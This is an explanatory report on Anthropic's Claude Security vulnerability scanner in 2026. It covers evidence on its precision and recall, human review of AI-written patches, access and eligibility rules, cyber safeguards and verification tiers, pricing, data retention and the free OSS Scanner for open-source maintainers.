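Anthropic's rule that a person must decide doesn't ensure that they decide well. Team Atlanta found that about 20% of patches from the best tools were wrong even after passing every automated check. At that rate, a careful reviewer who catches three-quarters of the wrong patches would let 5 through for every 100 patches reviewed, while a hurried reviewer who catches a quarter would let 15 through.

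No published study appears to have measured how many faulty Claude Security patches reviewers catch. The closest evidence is an experiment by Singh and colleagues, summarised in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code change labelled as the work of a human or an AI. The label had no statistically clear effect, but the developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. This is a concern for Claude Security because Anthropic promotes it for flaws that involve several parts of a program, where patches may be hardest to judge.

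Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 61.1% said they required more evidence to approve an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. If some doubt remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. But these are self-reports, and in Singh's experiment the AI label did not clearly make people more cautious.

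The survey also found that 55.2% of respondents considered their own reasoning through critical cases sufficient evidence for approving AI-written code, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. They relied less on test coverage, which makes sense for security patches because a project's tests can pass while the flaw is still there. But a reviewer's reasoning may be least reliable when the code is complex.

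*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found from GitHub records that reviewers took longer over security-related pull requests from AI agents, engaged with them more and applied stricter criteria. These findings don't measure how many faults the reviewers caught. According to *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers often judge AI contributions by code quality and the completeness of the tests. A patch that does well on both could still contain an injection flaw or path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder. The same study found that these were among the most frequent weaknesses in agents' security patches.

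Reviewers' choices can also depend on who they think wrote a patch. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) gave participants four real vulnerabilities in Java programs, each with one patch by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants chose the patch they preferred, and the researchers then told them, falsely, that a human had written one of the two. Some switched to the supposedly human patch, but most paid no attention to where the patches came from.

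Besides correctness, participants favoured patches that clearly showed how they fixed the vulnerability, kept the program's existing functions and looked easy to install. All eight patches worked, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed a faulty one. But the preference for clear explanations could be a weakness, because Claude can also explain a wrong patch clearly.

Some participants had hardly read the code. The researchers asked simple factual questions, such as the name of a method that a patch had added, and discarded 26 of 119 responses because most of the answers were wrong. The discarded responses all came from students, who received course credit for taking part, while all 14 professionals passed. Professionals might do worse outside a study, when they have 50 patches to approve before a deadline.

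People's own patches aren't a perfect standard either. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which eight PhD students repaired vulnerabilities with and without a chatbot. Hidden tests checked for "fake fixes", which pass the visible functional tests but leave a security flaw. The students produced two fake fixes in 16 attempts by hand and none in 16 with the chatbot. The pilot is far too small to show that the chatbot helped, and its participants wrote patches instead of reviewing them.

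### Why Anthropic doesn't apply patches automatically

Even an imperfect review can prevent serious damage. If Claude put the ownership check in find_order and applied the patch overnight, staff could be unable to look up any customer's order the next morning. Changed or broken behaviour was the most common mistake among the wrong patches Team Atlanta sorted. Applying the backwards suggestion to curl would have created a vulnerability where there had been none.

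Attackers can still use the original flaw while a patch waits for approval. If the order page exposes home addresses, the shop could switch the page off for an afternoon while a developer checks the patch. This inconveniences customers, but it is easy to undo and doesn't require anyone to trust code they haven't read.

Teams can also save time by adjusting the review to the patch. A patch that adds two lines to one page, with a test that failed before the change and passes after it, may need only a few minutes of review. A patch that changes the login code in three repositories needs a reviewer who knows all three, even if it has to wait until that person is available.

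## How many real vulnerabilities Claude finds

Precision is the share of a scanner's reports that are real. Measuring how many vulnerabilities the scanner missed takes a second number, recall, which is the share of the real vulnerabilities that it reports. If the web shop has ten flaws and a scan reports four of them plus one false alarm, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. Recall is harder to measure because somebody has to know about the six flaws the scan missed.

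Anthropic doesn't appear to have published either number for the hosted version. At the launch, VentureBeat asked for the false positive rate before and after Claude checks its own findings, but its article gives no figure.

The remaining evidence is Anthropic's research, customers' statements and tests by other companies. The research measures Claude models, usually with different tools and more human checking than a customer gets. The customers used the product but give almost no numbers. Most outside tests used Claude Code with a written prompt, and only one ran Claude Security itself.

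### The 500 vulnerabilities announced in February

On 5 February 2026, Carlini and colleagues announced that they had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software with Claude Opus 4.6. Some had gone unnoticed for decades, in projects that fuzzers had tested for years. This research was separate from Claude Code Security, which Anthropic launched 15 days later, and people validated every bug, so customers can't use the number to predict what a scan will find. Anthropic cited the number again at the launch, and some readers mistook it for a result of the product. CSIS, for example, wrote that developers had found the flaws using Claude Code Security.

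The figure of 500 is hard to interpret even as a measure of the model. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many projects Claude searched, what the search cost or how many suspected flaws turned out to be false. They describe only three of the bugs, in GhostScript, OpenSC and CGIF. There was a good reason to withhold details of the others, since publishing unfixed flaws would have helped attackers, but outsiders could examine only those three and had to take Anthropic's word for the rest.

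Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) first reported the news. Hacker News readers laughed at it and assumed it was an advertisement, according to a reply by Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, quoted by Willison (2026). Ptacek wrote that working vulnerability researchers did not think it was a joke, and that finding vulnerabilities may suit language models better than any other software engineering problem. The work follows patterns, there are many public examples to learn from, and a model can test each guess and use the result to make the next one. Ptacek added that AI companies have little reason to fake such results because they are rich enough to buy them.

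These arguments make the claim plausible, but they can't confirm the count. If spending more money can uncover more vulnerabilities, the total may depend as much on what Anthropic spent as on how good the model is.

### Firefox

Anthropic's project with Mozilla is better evidence because Mozilla rated the bugs itself. Ben Asher and colleagues first asked Opus 4.6 to reproduce old Firefox vulnerabilities. It reproduced a high percentage of them, but some may have been in its training data, so the researchers then asked it to find new vulnerabilities in the current version.

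After twenty minutes, Claude reported a use-after-free, an error in which a program uses memory after freeing it. By the time the researchers had validated and submitted that bug, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program it was testing.

Claude found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities fixed in 2025. This result is hard to reconcile with the opinion of threat researchers, reported in CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out embedded security scanning for Claude*, that AI models were most effective at finding lower-impact bugs.

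Claude scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, and the researchers submitted 112 reports. Mozilla had encouraged them to send every crash, even if it might not matter for security, so the 90 reports not counted as vulnerabilities weren't necessarily false positives.

Bugs rated high severity could still be hard to exploit. The researchers had Claude try several hundred times to turn the bugs into working attacks, which cost about $4,000 in model use. Claude succeeded in two cases, and only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections.

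### What CyberGym asks a model to do

The Firefox project can't show how many vulnerabilities Claude missed, because nobody knows how many there were. A benchmark can give a better measure because its vulnerabilities are already known. In October 2026, Anthropic wrote that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in a benchmark called CyberGym at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

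Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 old vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. Each task works as follows:

1. The model receives the code from before the fix and a short description of the vulnerability, such as its type, cause and approximate location.
2. It writes an input meant to trigger the vulnerability, runs it, and can revise it after seeing what happens.
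3. The benchmark runs the final input on the program from before and after the fix. The model succeeds only if the old version crashes and the fixed one doesn't.

"Finding" therefore overstates what the model does. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, points out that this version of the benchmark, Level 1, isn't meant to test discovery, although most published results come from it. It is like telling Claude that the shop's order page shows strangers' orders and asking for proof, whereas in a scan Claude has to notice the problem first. Level 0 is closer to a scan because the model gets the code without a description of the vulnerability.

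Scores at Level 1 have still risen sharply. In the original paper, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of the tasks. Anthropic later reported 28.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a spending limit of $2 per vulnerability. According to TechSpot, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Claude Mythos Preview 83.1%. Depthfirst writes that several companies now claim more than 90%.

Test conditions affect these scores. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving all of CyberGym in late 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the newer Opus 4.6's score of 66.6%. Perhaps one test allowed more attempts or spending than the other.

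CyberGym covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++, so it provides little evidence about flaws like the one on the order page. It also can't measure false alarms, because every task contains a real vulnerability, unlike most of the code a scanner checks.

### How many reports hold up

Later scans of open-source projects give a better idea of precision, at least for serious findings. Anthropic had Mythos Preview scan more than 1,000 projects, and the model reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, assessed 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real. This answers much of the February criticism, since people outside Anthropic have now confirmed far more than 500 vulnerabilities, although a newer model found them. But the reviewers looked mainly at the findings Claude rated most serious. Help Net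 Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reported that 21,119 had received no outside review.

Two results from Anthropic's free OSS Scanner suggest that the share of findings that are real vulnerabilities depends heavily on severity. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that penetration testers checked 97 high and critical findings from an early version and judged 96 genuine, though 11 of these duplicated other findings or known issues. The curl maintainers accepted only 5 of the 45 reports they received as vulnerabilities, though most of the others were ordinary bugs.

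The two samples differed in severity. The penetration testers saw only high and critical findings, while Stenberg writes that OSS Scanner had rated one of curl's 45 findings medium and the other 44 low. A team that starts with its most severe Claude Security findings may therefore find the later ones less reliable.

All these findings involved more checking or different tools than the hosted version provides. OSS Scanner, for example, sends maintainers a way to reproduce each flaw. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that a working attack makes a report easy to verify, and that Anthropic's reports were as good as people's, and sometimes better.

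### The 493 issues in 25 projects

In October 2026 Anthropic also reported 493 issues in 25 open-source projects, but Claude wasn't looking for individual vulnerabilities. *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* (Rohlf, 2026) describes how Claude mapped each program's attack surface, the code that an attacker can reach, so that developers could remove or restrict whatever users didn't need.

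Suppose the web shop still has a page for importing orders from a supplier it no longer uses. The shop can reduce its attack surface by switching the page off. It doesn't need to check the page for vulnerabilities, because outsiders can no longer reach it. Rohlf argues that reducing the attack surface works better at scale than fixing flaws one by one, since fixing even a critical flaw reveals nothing about the others. However, switching pages off wouldn't solve the problem with the order page, which customers need.

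*Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude went through more than five million lines of code and listed over 17,000 configuration options. Claude found 162 security-sensitive combinations of settings that the software accepted without a warning, and in 94 of them one setting switched off a protection. In one case, an administrator could require every client to prove its identity with a certificate, but a second setting, meant only to delay the check, had turned it off completely for 21 years.

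Claude also counted 93 places where people who hadn't logged in could reach code unnecessarily. All 11 projects that required a login had at least one.

The certificate problem would count as a vulnerability by most definitions, but code that is merely more exposed than it needs to be would not. Adding the 493 issues to the 500 vulnerabilities, or comparing the two numbers, therefore makes little sense. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the work had practical results, including fixes in OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to other computers.

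### What customers reported

Anthropic included five customer statements in its April 2026 announcement:

- Suha Can, chief security officer of the delivery company DoorDash, said that Claude Security found deep vulnerabilities accurately and sent them into the company's existing workflow.
- Krzysztof Katowicz-Kowalewski, a product security engineer, described "novel, high-quality findings" from early tests of the preview.
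- Greg Janowiak, an information security officer, said the tool understood the business logic behind the code.
- Chiara La Valle, a head of security, praised the quality of the scans and expected less work on triage.
- Matt Aromatorio, also a head of security, said that patches built with the tool had closed real vulnerabilities in minutes instead of days.

These people work in security and can presumably recognise a useless report. But none of them said how many findings they checked or how many were false. Anthropic also chose the five from hundreds of organisations that had tried the preview, and was unlikely to publish a complaint.

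More numbers from customers wouldn't give a detection rate, because customers can't see what a scan missed. A company with 50 vulnerabilities might be pleased with a report of six real ones and never learn about the other 44.

### Outside tests

Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) appears to be the only published outside test of Claude Security itself. In June 2026, Semgrep, which sells a competing scanner, compared four tools on open-source code whose vulnerabilities its own researchers had already established.

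Claude Security ran on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time. Semgrep also gave Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 a detailed prompt that explained what to look for and how to investigate. Semgrep's own product, Semgrep Multimodal, uses static analysis to list the places worth checking and then has Opus 4.8 examine them one at a time.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | Cost per real vulnerability found |
|---|---|---|---|
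| Claude Security (Opus 4.8) | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 |
| Prompt only (Opus 4.8) | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 |
| Prompt only (GPT 5.5) | 68.8% | 9.2% | $0.68 |
| Semgrep Multimodal (Opus 4.8) | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 |

At these rates, Claude Security would find about 12 of every 100 real vulnerabilities and add about 7 false reports. The same model with a good prompt did slightly better at roughly a hundredth of the cost. This is awkward for Anthropic because the hosted version's separate checks should have given it higher precision than a single prompt.

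Semgrep's interest in the result is one reason to be cautious, but there are others. Semgrep doesn't say how many repositories or vulnerabilities it used, so the percentages could be based on few findings. The prompts also named the types of vulnerability Semgrep was looking for, while Claude Security searches for many types. If Semgrep counted only the types it named, Claude Security would have used part of its budget on findings that didn't count.

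The test also predates the August move to Mythos 5 and the October rebuild. Either change could have improved recall, but nobody seems to have published a new test.

Semgrep attributes the low recall to poor coverage. It found that models are good at judging whether a particular endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests) is vulnerable, but a model exploring a repository on its own missed up to 90% of the endpoints.

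A test by another security company points to the same problem. In *Fluid Attacks' AI SAST outperformed coding agents in our vulnerability benchmark*, Moya describes an undated comparison on 100 real vulnerabilities and 100 decoys (code that looks vulnerable but is safe). Half of each group involved SQL injection and half involved cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets their own code to run in another user's browser. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each received one long prompt asking for an audit of the whole codebase. A tool got credit only if it named the right file, function and type of flaw.

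| Tool | Model | Real vulnerabilities found, out of 100 | Decoys flagged, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8 | 0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 9 | 2 |
| Fluid Attacks' scanner | GPT-5.5 | 19 | 14 |
| Fluid Attacks' scanner | Claude Opus 4.8 | 47 | 30 |
| Fluid Attacks' scanner | gpt-5-mini | 72 | 66 |

Claude Code's perfect record on the decoys is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because it couldn't have misreported a decoy in a file it never opened. The codebases averaged about 1.4 million lines, and Claude Code's runs cost about $8 each, so it probably read only a small part of the code. It found none of the 50 cross-site scripting flaws.

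The winning scanner flagged 72 real vulnerabilities and 66 decoys, so it could hardly tell the two apart. A team using it would catch far more flaws but would have to review many more false reports.

Claude Code did much better on small programs. In *AI code review has come a long way*, Chaddha and Cao tested it on three web applications written by AI coding tools, with about 30,000 lines of code in total. They ran its built-in security review with Opus 4.6, then prompted it once to search again and once to check its findings. It found 41 of 74 confirmed vulnerabilities (55%) and reported 24 false positives, for a precision of 63%.

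Chaddha and Cao work for ProjectDiscovery, whose own tool, Neo, found the most vulnerabilities, 66. Neo used the same Claude model but also tested the running applications. Every tool's true recall is probably lower than measured, because the 74 vulnerabilities include only those that at least one tool reported.

This test is also the most informative about conventional scanners. Snyk and Invicti found none of the 21 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, most of which involved permissions, workflows or business rules. That supports Anthropic's claim that Claude can find flaws that pattern matching misses. But the AI-written applications in the test contained few of the classic mistakes that conventional scanners look for, so Snyk and Invicti might do better on older code.

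Claude Code also missed a flaw much like the one on the order page. In one application, users could file disputes that belonged to other users because the program didn't check ownership, and only Neo found it. In one false positive, Claude warned that users might make themselves administrators by adding an extra field when they updated their profile, but the program ignored all but a short list of safe fields.

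Claude's precision seems to have improved. In Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), Claude Code with Sonnet 4 found 46 real vulnerabilities in 11 Python web applications, but 86% of its reports were false. In the two 2026 tests with comparable figures, by Semgrep and ProjectDiscovery, 29% to 37% of reports were false when Claude models worked without the vendor's own tool. The tests used different code and prompts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

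In all three newer tests, the company that ran the test sold the tool that found the most vulnerabilities. None of these tests included a scanner from Google.

A team can get a more relevant estimate by running Claude Security on an old version of its own code, containing vulnerabilities the team has since fixed, and counting how many Claude reports. The team should copy that version into a new repository without the later history, or Claude might find the flaws by looking at their fixes.

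## Access for Enterprise and Team customers

Anthropic released Claude Code Security in February 2026 as a limited research preview, in which a company gives an unfinished product to selected users and changes it in response to their feedback. Anthropic invited customers on two of its business plans, Enterprise and Team, to apply for early access. Those it accepted worked directly with its staff to improve the tool.

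Applicants joined a waitlist. On the application page, Anthropic set two conditions:

- The company had to own the code and hold all the rights needed to scan it. It could not scan code that belonged to someone else or that it had licensed, apart from open-source projects that it maintained or actively contributed to.
- A representative of the company's security team had to have approved its use of the preview.

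The first condition ruled out some legitimate work. A consultancy could not scan a client's program, and the web shop could not scan a payment system it had licensed from a supplier, even if it had the source code. The second condition probably protected the customer as much as it protected anyone else, because a scan gives whoever starts it a list of the company's weaknesses.

By December, the published terms no longer mentioned the security team's approval. An owner of the customer's account now turns the service on. The ownership rule remains, but Anthropic now exempts open-source code in the customer's own codebase. This matters in practice because most modern programs contain open-source code.

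### Why Anthropic restricted access

The sample report can help the shop fix the flaw in its order page, or help a thief collect home addresses. At launch, Anthropic cited this double use as a reason for caution and said it wanted to work with the first customers to make sure the tool was "deployed responsibly".

The ownership rule addresses the problem directly, but it depends largely on the customer's word. Connecting a repository shows only that the customer can read the code, which doesn't prove ownership. Someone with a stolen copy could put it in a new repository and scan it there, but they would need an account on a business plan, so Anthropic would have a paying customer to trace.

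### Blocked requests and verified users

Anthropic also restricts what people can ask its models to do. It introduced detection of cyber misuse with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. With Opus 4.7 in April, it added safeguards that automatically block requests suggesting a prohibited or high-risk use.

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page from July, divides blocked requests into two groups. The first covers work with almost no honest purpose, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. The second covers work that both attackers and defenders do, such as writing exploits for vulnerabilities. Penetration testers do this as part of their job, so Anthropic lets them apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes only the second group of blocks. Anthropic acknowledged that it would sometimes reject eligible applicants by mistake, and that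 approved users might still have requests blocked.

The program had a single level until 6 October, when Anthropic split it into three. The table is based on the December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Individuals and organisations on any paid plan | No default limit |
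| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations on the Enterprise plan or Anthropic's API | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | The same organisations, after a review involving the US government | 25 |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. According to the October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic may refuse an organisation if it cannot confirm who the organisation is or fears that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

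It is unclear how much security work people can do without joining the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Yet Anthropic wrote on the program's page that month that everyone could still use those models to review code and find vulnerabilities in their own source code. An ordinary plugin scan should therefore be allowed, but a user who then asks Claude to prove a finding with a working exploit may need Defense Access.

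### Findings from Mythos without access to Mythos

Claude Mythos posed a harder problem because it is much better at cyberattacks. In April, Anthropic gave the first version, Mythos Preview, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, from June, says a general release would need highly robust safeguards. Anthropic had not yet built these and knew of no other AI developer that had.

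The August move to Mythos 5 avoided this problem because customers of the hosted version received only findings and suggested fixes. Anthropic planned similar arrangements for other companies' security products, in which Mythos would run a fixed task in the background.

The rebuilt version doesn't let users type requests to Mythos. In December, the chat in each project and fix sessions both ran on models that the customer's organisation allowed. If a user asks one of those models to turn a finding into an attack, that model's own safeguards apply. Customers don't need to join the Cyber Verification Program to get findings from Mythos.

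This arrangement gives the most protection when exploiting a flaw is much harder than finding it. In the Firefox project, for example, Claude found many more vulnerabilities than it could exploit. The arrangement gives no such protection for the order page, because anyone who understands the finding can carry out the attack in a browser. For flaws like this, the ownership rule and the limits on who can become a customer matter more than hiding the model.

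Since October, verified users in all three tiers have also been able to use Mythos directly. An independent researcher on Anthropic's Pro plan can apply with a passport and a description of their work.

### Eligibility by date

Team customers could use the hosted version only if they got into the preview. The table shows how eligibility and the scanning model changed during 2026.

| Date | Who could use the hosted version | Model that scanned |
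|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Enterprise and Team customers whose applications Anthropic accepted | Not named in the launch post |
| 30 April | All Enterprise customers | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 21 August | All Enterprise customers | Claude Mythos 5 |
| 21 October | All Enterprise customers | Several Claude models, including Mythos |
| December | All Enterprise customers | A Mythos model, with others for small jobs |

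The scanning model also changed between April and August, since Semgrep tested the service on Opus 4.8 in June.

In its April announcement, Anthropic said that access for Team and Max customers was "coming soon". Max is a plan for individuals who use Claude heavily. Anthropic later added a note to the announcement saying that "Max" now also covers the Ultra plan, which did not exist in April. More than seven months after the announcement, Anthropic's help page still listed access only for Enterprise customers.

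On that page, Anthropic gives no reason for the delay for Team customers. Concern about misuse of Mythos can't be the whole explanation, because a Team customer can apply for Defense Access and then use the model directly. Cost or the work of supporting many small customers may play a part. A Team customer who wants the hosted version has to move to Enterprise or wait.

### What the plugin offers everyone else

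The plugin is available to far more people. According to Anthropic, it works with any paid plan, Anthropic's API, or Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock. It also requires Python 3.9 or later, and Pro subscribers must first turn on "Dynamic workflows", a setting that lets the plugin coordinate its agents.

Team customers who use the plugin do without the hosted version's shared project page, roles and automatic fix tracking.

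They probably don't get Mythos either. On its November product page, Anthropic says that Mythos scans run only in the hosted version, but also that the plugin uses whichever models the user's Claude Code account offers. Defense Access adds Mythos to the models a Team customer can use, and Anthropic doesn't explain whether the plugin could then scan with it.

Plugin users may scan code they own or "have permission to test", so a consultancy could scan a client's program with the client's consent. The hosted version's terms forbid this.

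A scan in a Claude Code session counts towards the user's normal usage, and Anthropic warns that scanning a codebase can take up a lot of it. The most thorough setting for scanning changes uses several times as much as an ordinary high-effort scan. The GitHub Actions job can't use a paid plan, so a Team customer who wants to scan every pull request automatically also needs API access or a cloud provider.

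The models' safeguards can interrupt a plugin scan as well. Users can normally resume a scan that stopped early, but they have to start again if safeguards stopped one of its agents.

### Seats and charges

Every user of the hosted version needs a seat that includes Claude Code. In the spring, Anthropic called this a premium seat. Companies on seat-based Enterprise plans must also turn on usage credits, which pay for work beyond what the subscription covers.

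Administrators who assign custom roles must grant access to both Claude Code and Claude Security. The shortcut that grants every generally available feature excludes Claude Security while it is in beta, so a new user may have the right seat and still not see the service.

Anthropic charges for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and adds no platform fee. Customers pay for the tokens used to scan code, draft the threat model, run the project chat and check whether a fix worked. Larger repositories and more frequent changes therefore cost more, even if Claude finds nothing.

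Anthropic doesn't give a typical price on its help page. The costs in Semgrep's June test are a poor guide to a current monthly bill, because they predate the move to Mythos and the start of continuous scanning.

Continuous scanning can also incur charges without anyone starting a scan. When Anthropic moved projects from the old version in November, those with an active scan schedule normally began continuous monitoring within a day or two, while most others started out paused. Customers can pause any project, set a separate spending limit for Claude Security, and see each project's daily and month-to-date costs.

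### The launch credit

Enterprise customers, including those who bought through AWS Marketplace, can get up to $25,000 of free usage a month for two months. Anthropic applies the credit automatically. Unused credit doesn't carry over, and the two months run whether or not the customer scans anything.

The offer ends on 31 December 2026, but many customers lose it sooner. For organisations that already had Enterprise on 21 October, the second month ends at 00:00 UTC on 21 December, so they pay for the last eleven days of the year. Organisations that joined after 1 November get less than two full months because the offer ends first.

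The credit could make the service look cheaper than it is, so a customer should check the daily costs before the credit runs out. The days after the baseline scan are a better guide to ongoing costs than the day of the scan.

### Code hosts and stored data

The hosted version now supports GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run themselves, and other Git servers, in addition to GitHub.com, GitLab, Azure DevOps and Bitbucket. A company that runs its own server has to allow connections from Anthropic's published addresses.

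The hosted version doesn't support zero data retention. Anthropic says it may keep data where the law requires it or to deal with violations of its usage policy. Companies that manage their own encryption keys for data stored with Anthropic can't use Claude Security either, because that option turns it off.

Cornelißen considers the lack of zero data retention a serious drawback for teams in the European Union, because Claude reads the full source code and configuration and then describes the company's defences in a threat model. He advises teams to agree with their data protection and security staff on which repositories they may connect, and to check their contract with Anthropic. This advice is also sensible outside the EU, because code often contains passwords or customer data left there by accident.

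Anthropic says it requires data retention in the Cyber Verification Program because keeping data helps it look for misuse. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a possible compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring. Anthropic says eligible organisations will be able to store the data in cloud systems they control. The system was not yet generally available in December, and Anthropic had not said whether it would cover Claude Security.

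Customers who use the plugin because they need zero data retention may have fewer models to choose from. Anthropic refers to special exemptions from data retention for its Fable and Mythos models, which suggests that customers need an exemption to use those models under zero data retention.

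## Free access for open-source maintainers

In its February 2026 launch post for the preview, Anthropic also invited open-source maintainers to apply for free access and promised to handle their applications faster. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project and usually deal with its security reports.

Anthropic didn't explain in detail why it chose maintainers, but it said it planned to do more security work with the open-source community. It also needed maintainers' help, because it was still reporting the 500 or so vulnerabilities it had found in their code. The broader reason is that small teams, often of volunteers, maintain code that runs almost everywhere. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. Curl's security team had seven members in 2025. A fix to curl protects everyone who installs the new version,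 which is far more people than a fix to the web shop's order page would protect.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many maintainers applied or how many it admitted. Hundreds of organisations had tried the preview by the end of April, but it is unclear how many were open-source projects, or whether maintainers kept their free access after that. The application page suited volunteers poorly because Anthropic wrote its conditions for companies with security teams, and many open-source projects have no company or security team behind them.

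A week after the launch, Anthropic made maintainers a separate offer that is easy to confuse with this one. *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers* (Willison, 2026) describes six free months of a Claude plan that normally costs $200 a month. Applicants needed a project with at least 5,000 GitHub stars or a million monthly downloads from npm, a large collection of JavaScript packages, though Anthropic also encouraged maintainers of less visible but important projects to apply. Anthropic would give the free plan to up to 10,000 people, but this limit is not a count of maintainers who could use Claude Code Security. Someone who got the plan in March could have used it to run the plugin when that came out in July.

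### Which open-source code customers may scan

At launch, testers had to agree not to scan open-source projects, according to CyberScoop. By March, the application page allowed a company to scan open-source projects that it "maintains or actively contributes to". Either Anthropic changed the wording or CyberScoop left out the exception. A complete ban would have made little sense given Anthropic's invitation to maintainers.

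Anthropic has changed the test since December and now rules out open-source projects "other than those included in your company's codebase(s)". The table shows what each version allows if read literally.

| Code the company wants to scan | CyberScoop's account, February | Application page, March | Help page, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-source project it maintains | No | Yes | Only if the project is part of its codebase |
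| A project it actively contributes to | No | Yes | Only if the project is part of its codebase |
| A library inside its own program | No | Only if it also maintains or contributes to the library | Yes |
| An unrelated project | No | No | No |

Suppose the web shop keeps a copy of curl in its repository to contact a payment provider. Under the March rule, the shop could scan curl only if its developers also worked on curl. Under the December rule, it can scan its copy even if they don't, and so can any other Enterprise customer with a copy in its repository. It is less clear whether a library counts as "included" if the shop's build system downloads it automatically and the repository contains only its name.

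The December rule lets companies check code they depend on, which seems reasonable. But it could create more work for maintainers, since ten customers who scan the same library may each report the same flaw.

### How OSS Scanner works

Anthropic launched the free OSS Scanner on 8 October 2026 and runs the scans itself, using its strongest models.

Anthropic chooses projects using criteria similar to those of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. Anthropic accepts established projects that are critical to infrastructure and users' security. It considers whether attackers can reach the code remotely, as with a library that processes files from strangers, and how many people and projects depend on it. It also considers the project's age, licence and update frequency. New projects usually don't qualify, and neither do forks, unless they differ clearly from the original.

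A core maintainer applies by opening a pull request that adds the project to OSS Scanner's repository on GitHub. If it isn't obvious why the project matters for security, Anthropic suggests adding a sentence to explain. Anthropic then decides on each application case by case.

According to Pogorelec, the project then gets a first scan and a bundle of reports by email. Later scans look for newly introduced vulnerabilities and for older ones that earlier scans missed. They have no fixed schedule, and their frequency depends partly on demand and on how widely people use the project.

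Each report explains a suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and includes a fix if one is available. Maintainers can tell Anthropic what to test, which inputs an attacker might control, how to rate severity and what kind of patches they would find useful. These instructions serve some of the same purposes as the threat model in Claude Security.

Nobody reviews these reports before the maintainers do, and Anthropic warns that they can overstate a flaw's severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong. Unchecked reports don't carry the usual 90-day deadline, after which a reporter may publish a flaw even if nobody has fixed it. The 90 days may start if Anthropic later confirms the flaw and notifies the maintainers. Projects can pause the reports or leave the service.

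Anthropic presents OSS Scanner as a result of Project Glasswing, not of the preview, and hasn't described it as a replacement for the February offer. But in practice it is now the main free option, because the December help page for Claude Security lists access only for Enterprise customers and mentions no exception for maintainers. Maintainers accepted in February would have had a dashboard where they could start scans and review patches. OSS Scanner gives maintainers reports, but Anthropic decides when to scan.

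### From worthless reports to too many good ones

In 2025 curl's main problem was "slop", meaning worthless AI-generated reports. In July, Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of that year's security reports were slop, and that only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week, and some team members had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

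Curl had paid over $90,000 in rewards for 81 vulnerabilities since 2019. Stenberg worried that the money attracted people who knew little about security but hoped an AI model would find a vulnerability they could report for a reward. The project stopped its reward programme on 1 February 2026, but Stenberg still thought AI could be useful for security. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports on a talk in which he described both the poor reports and AI tools that sometimes found flaws other tools had missed.

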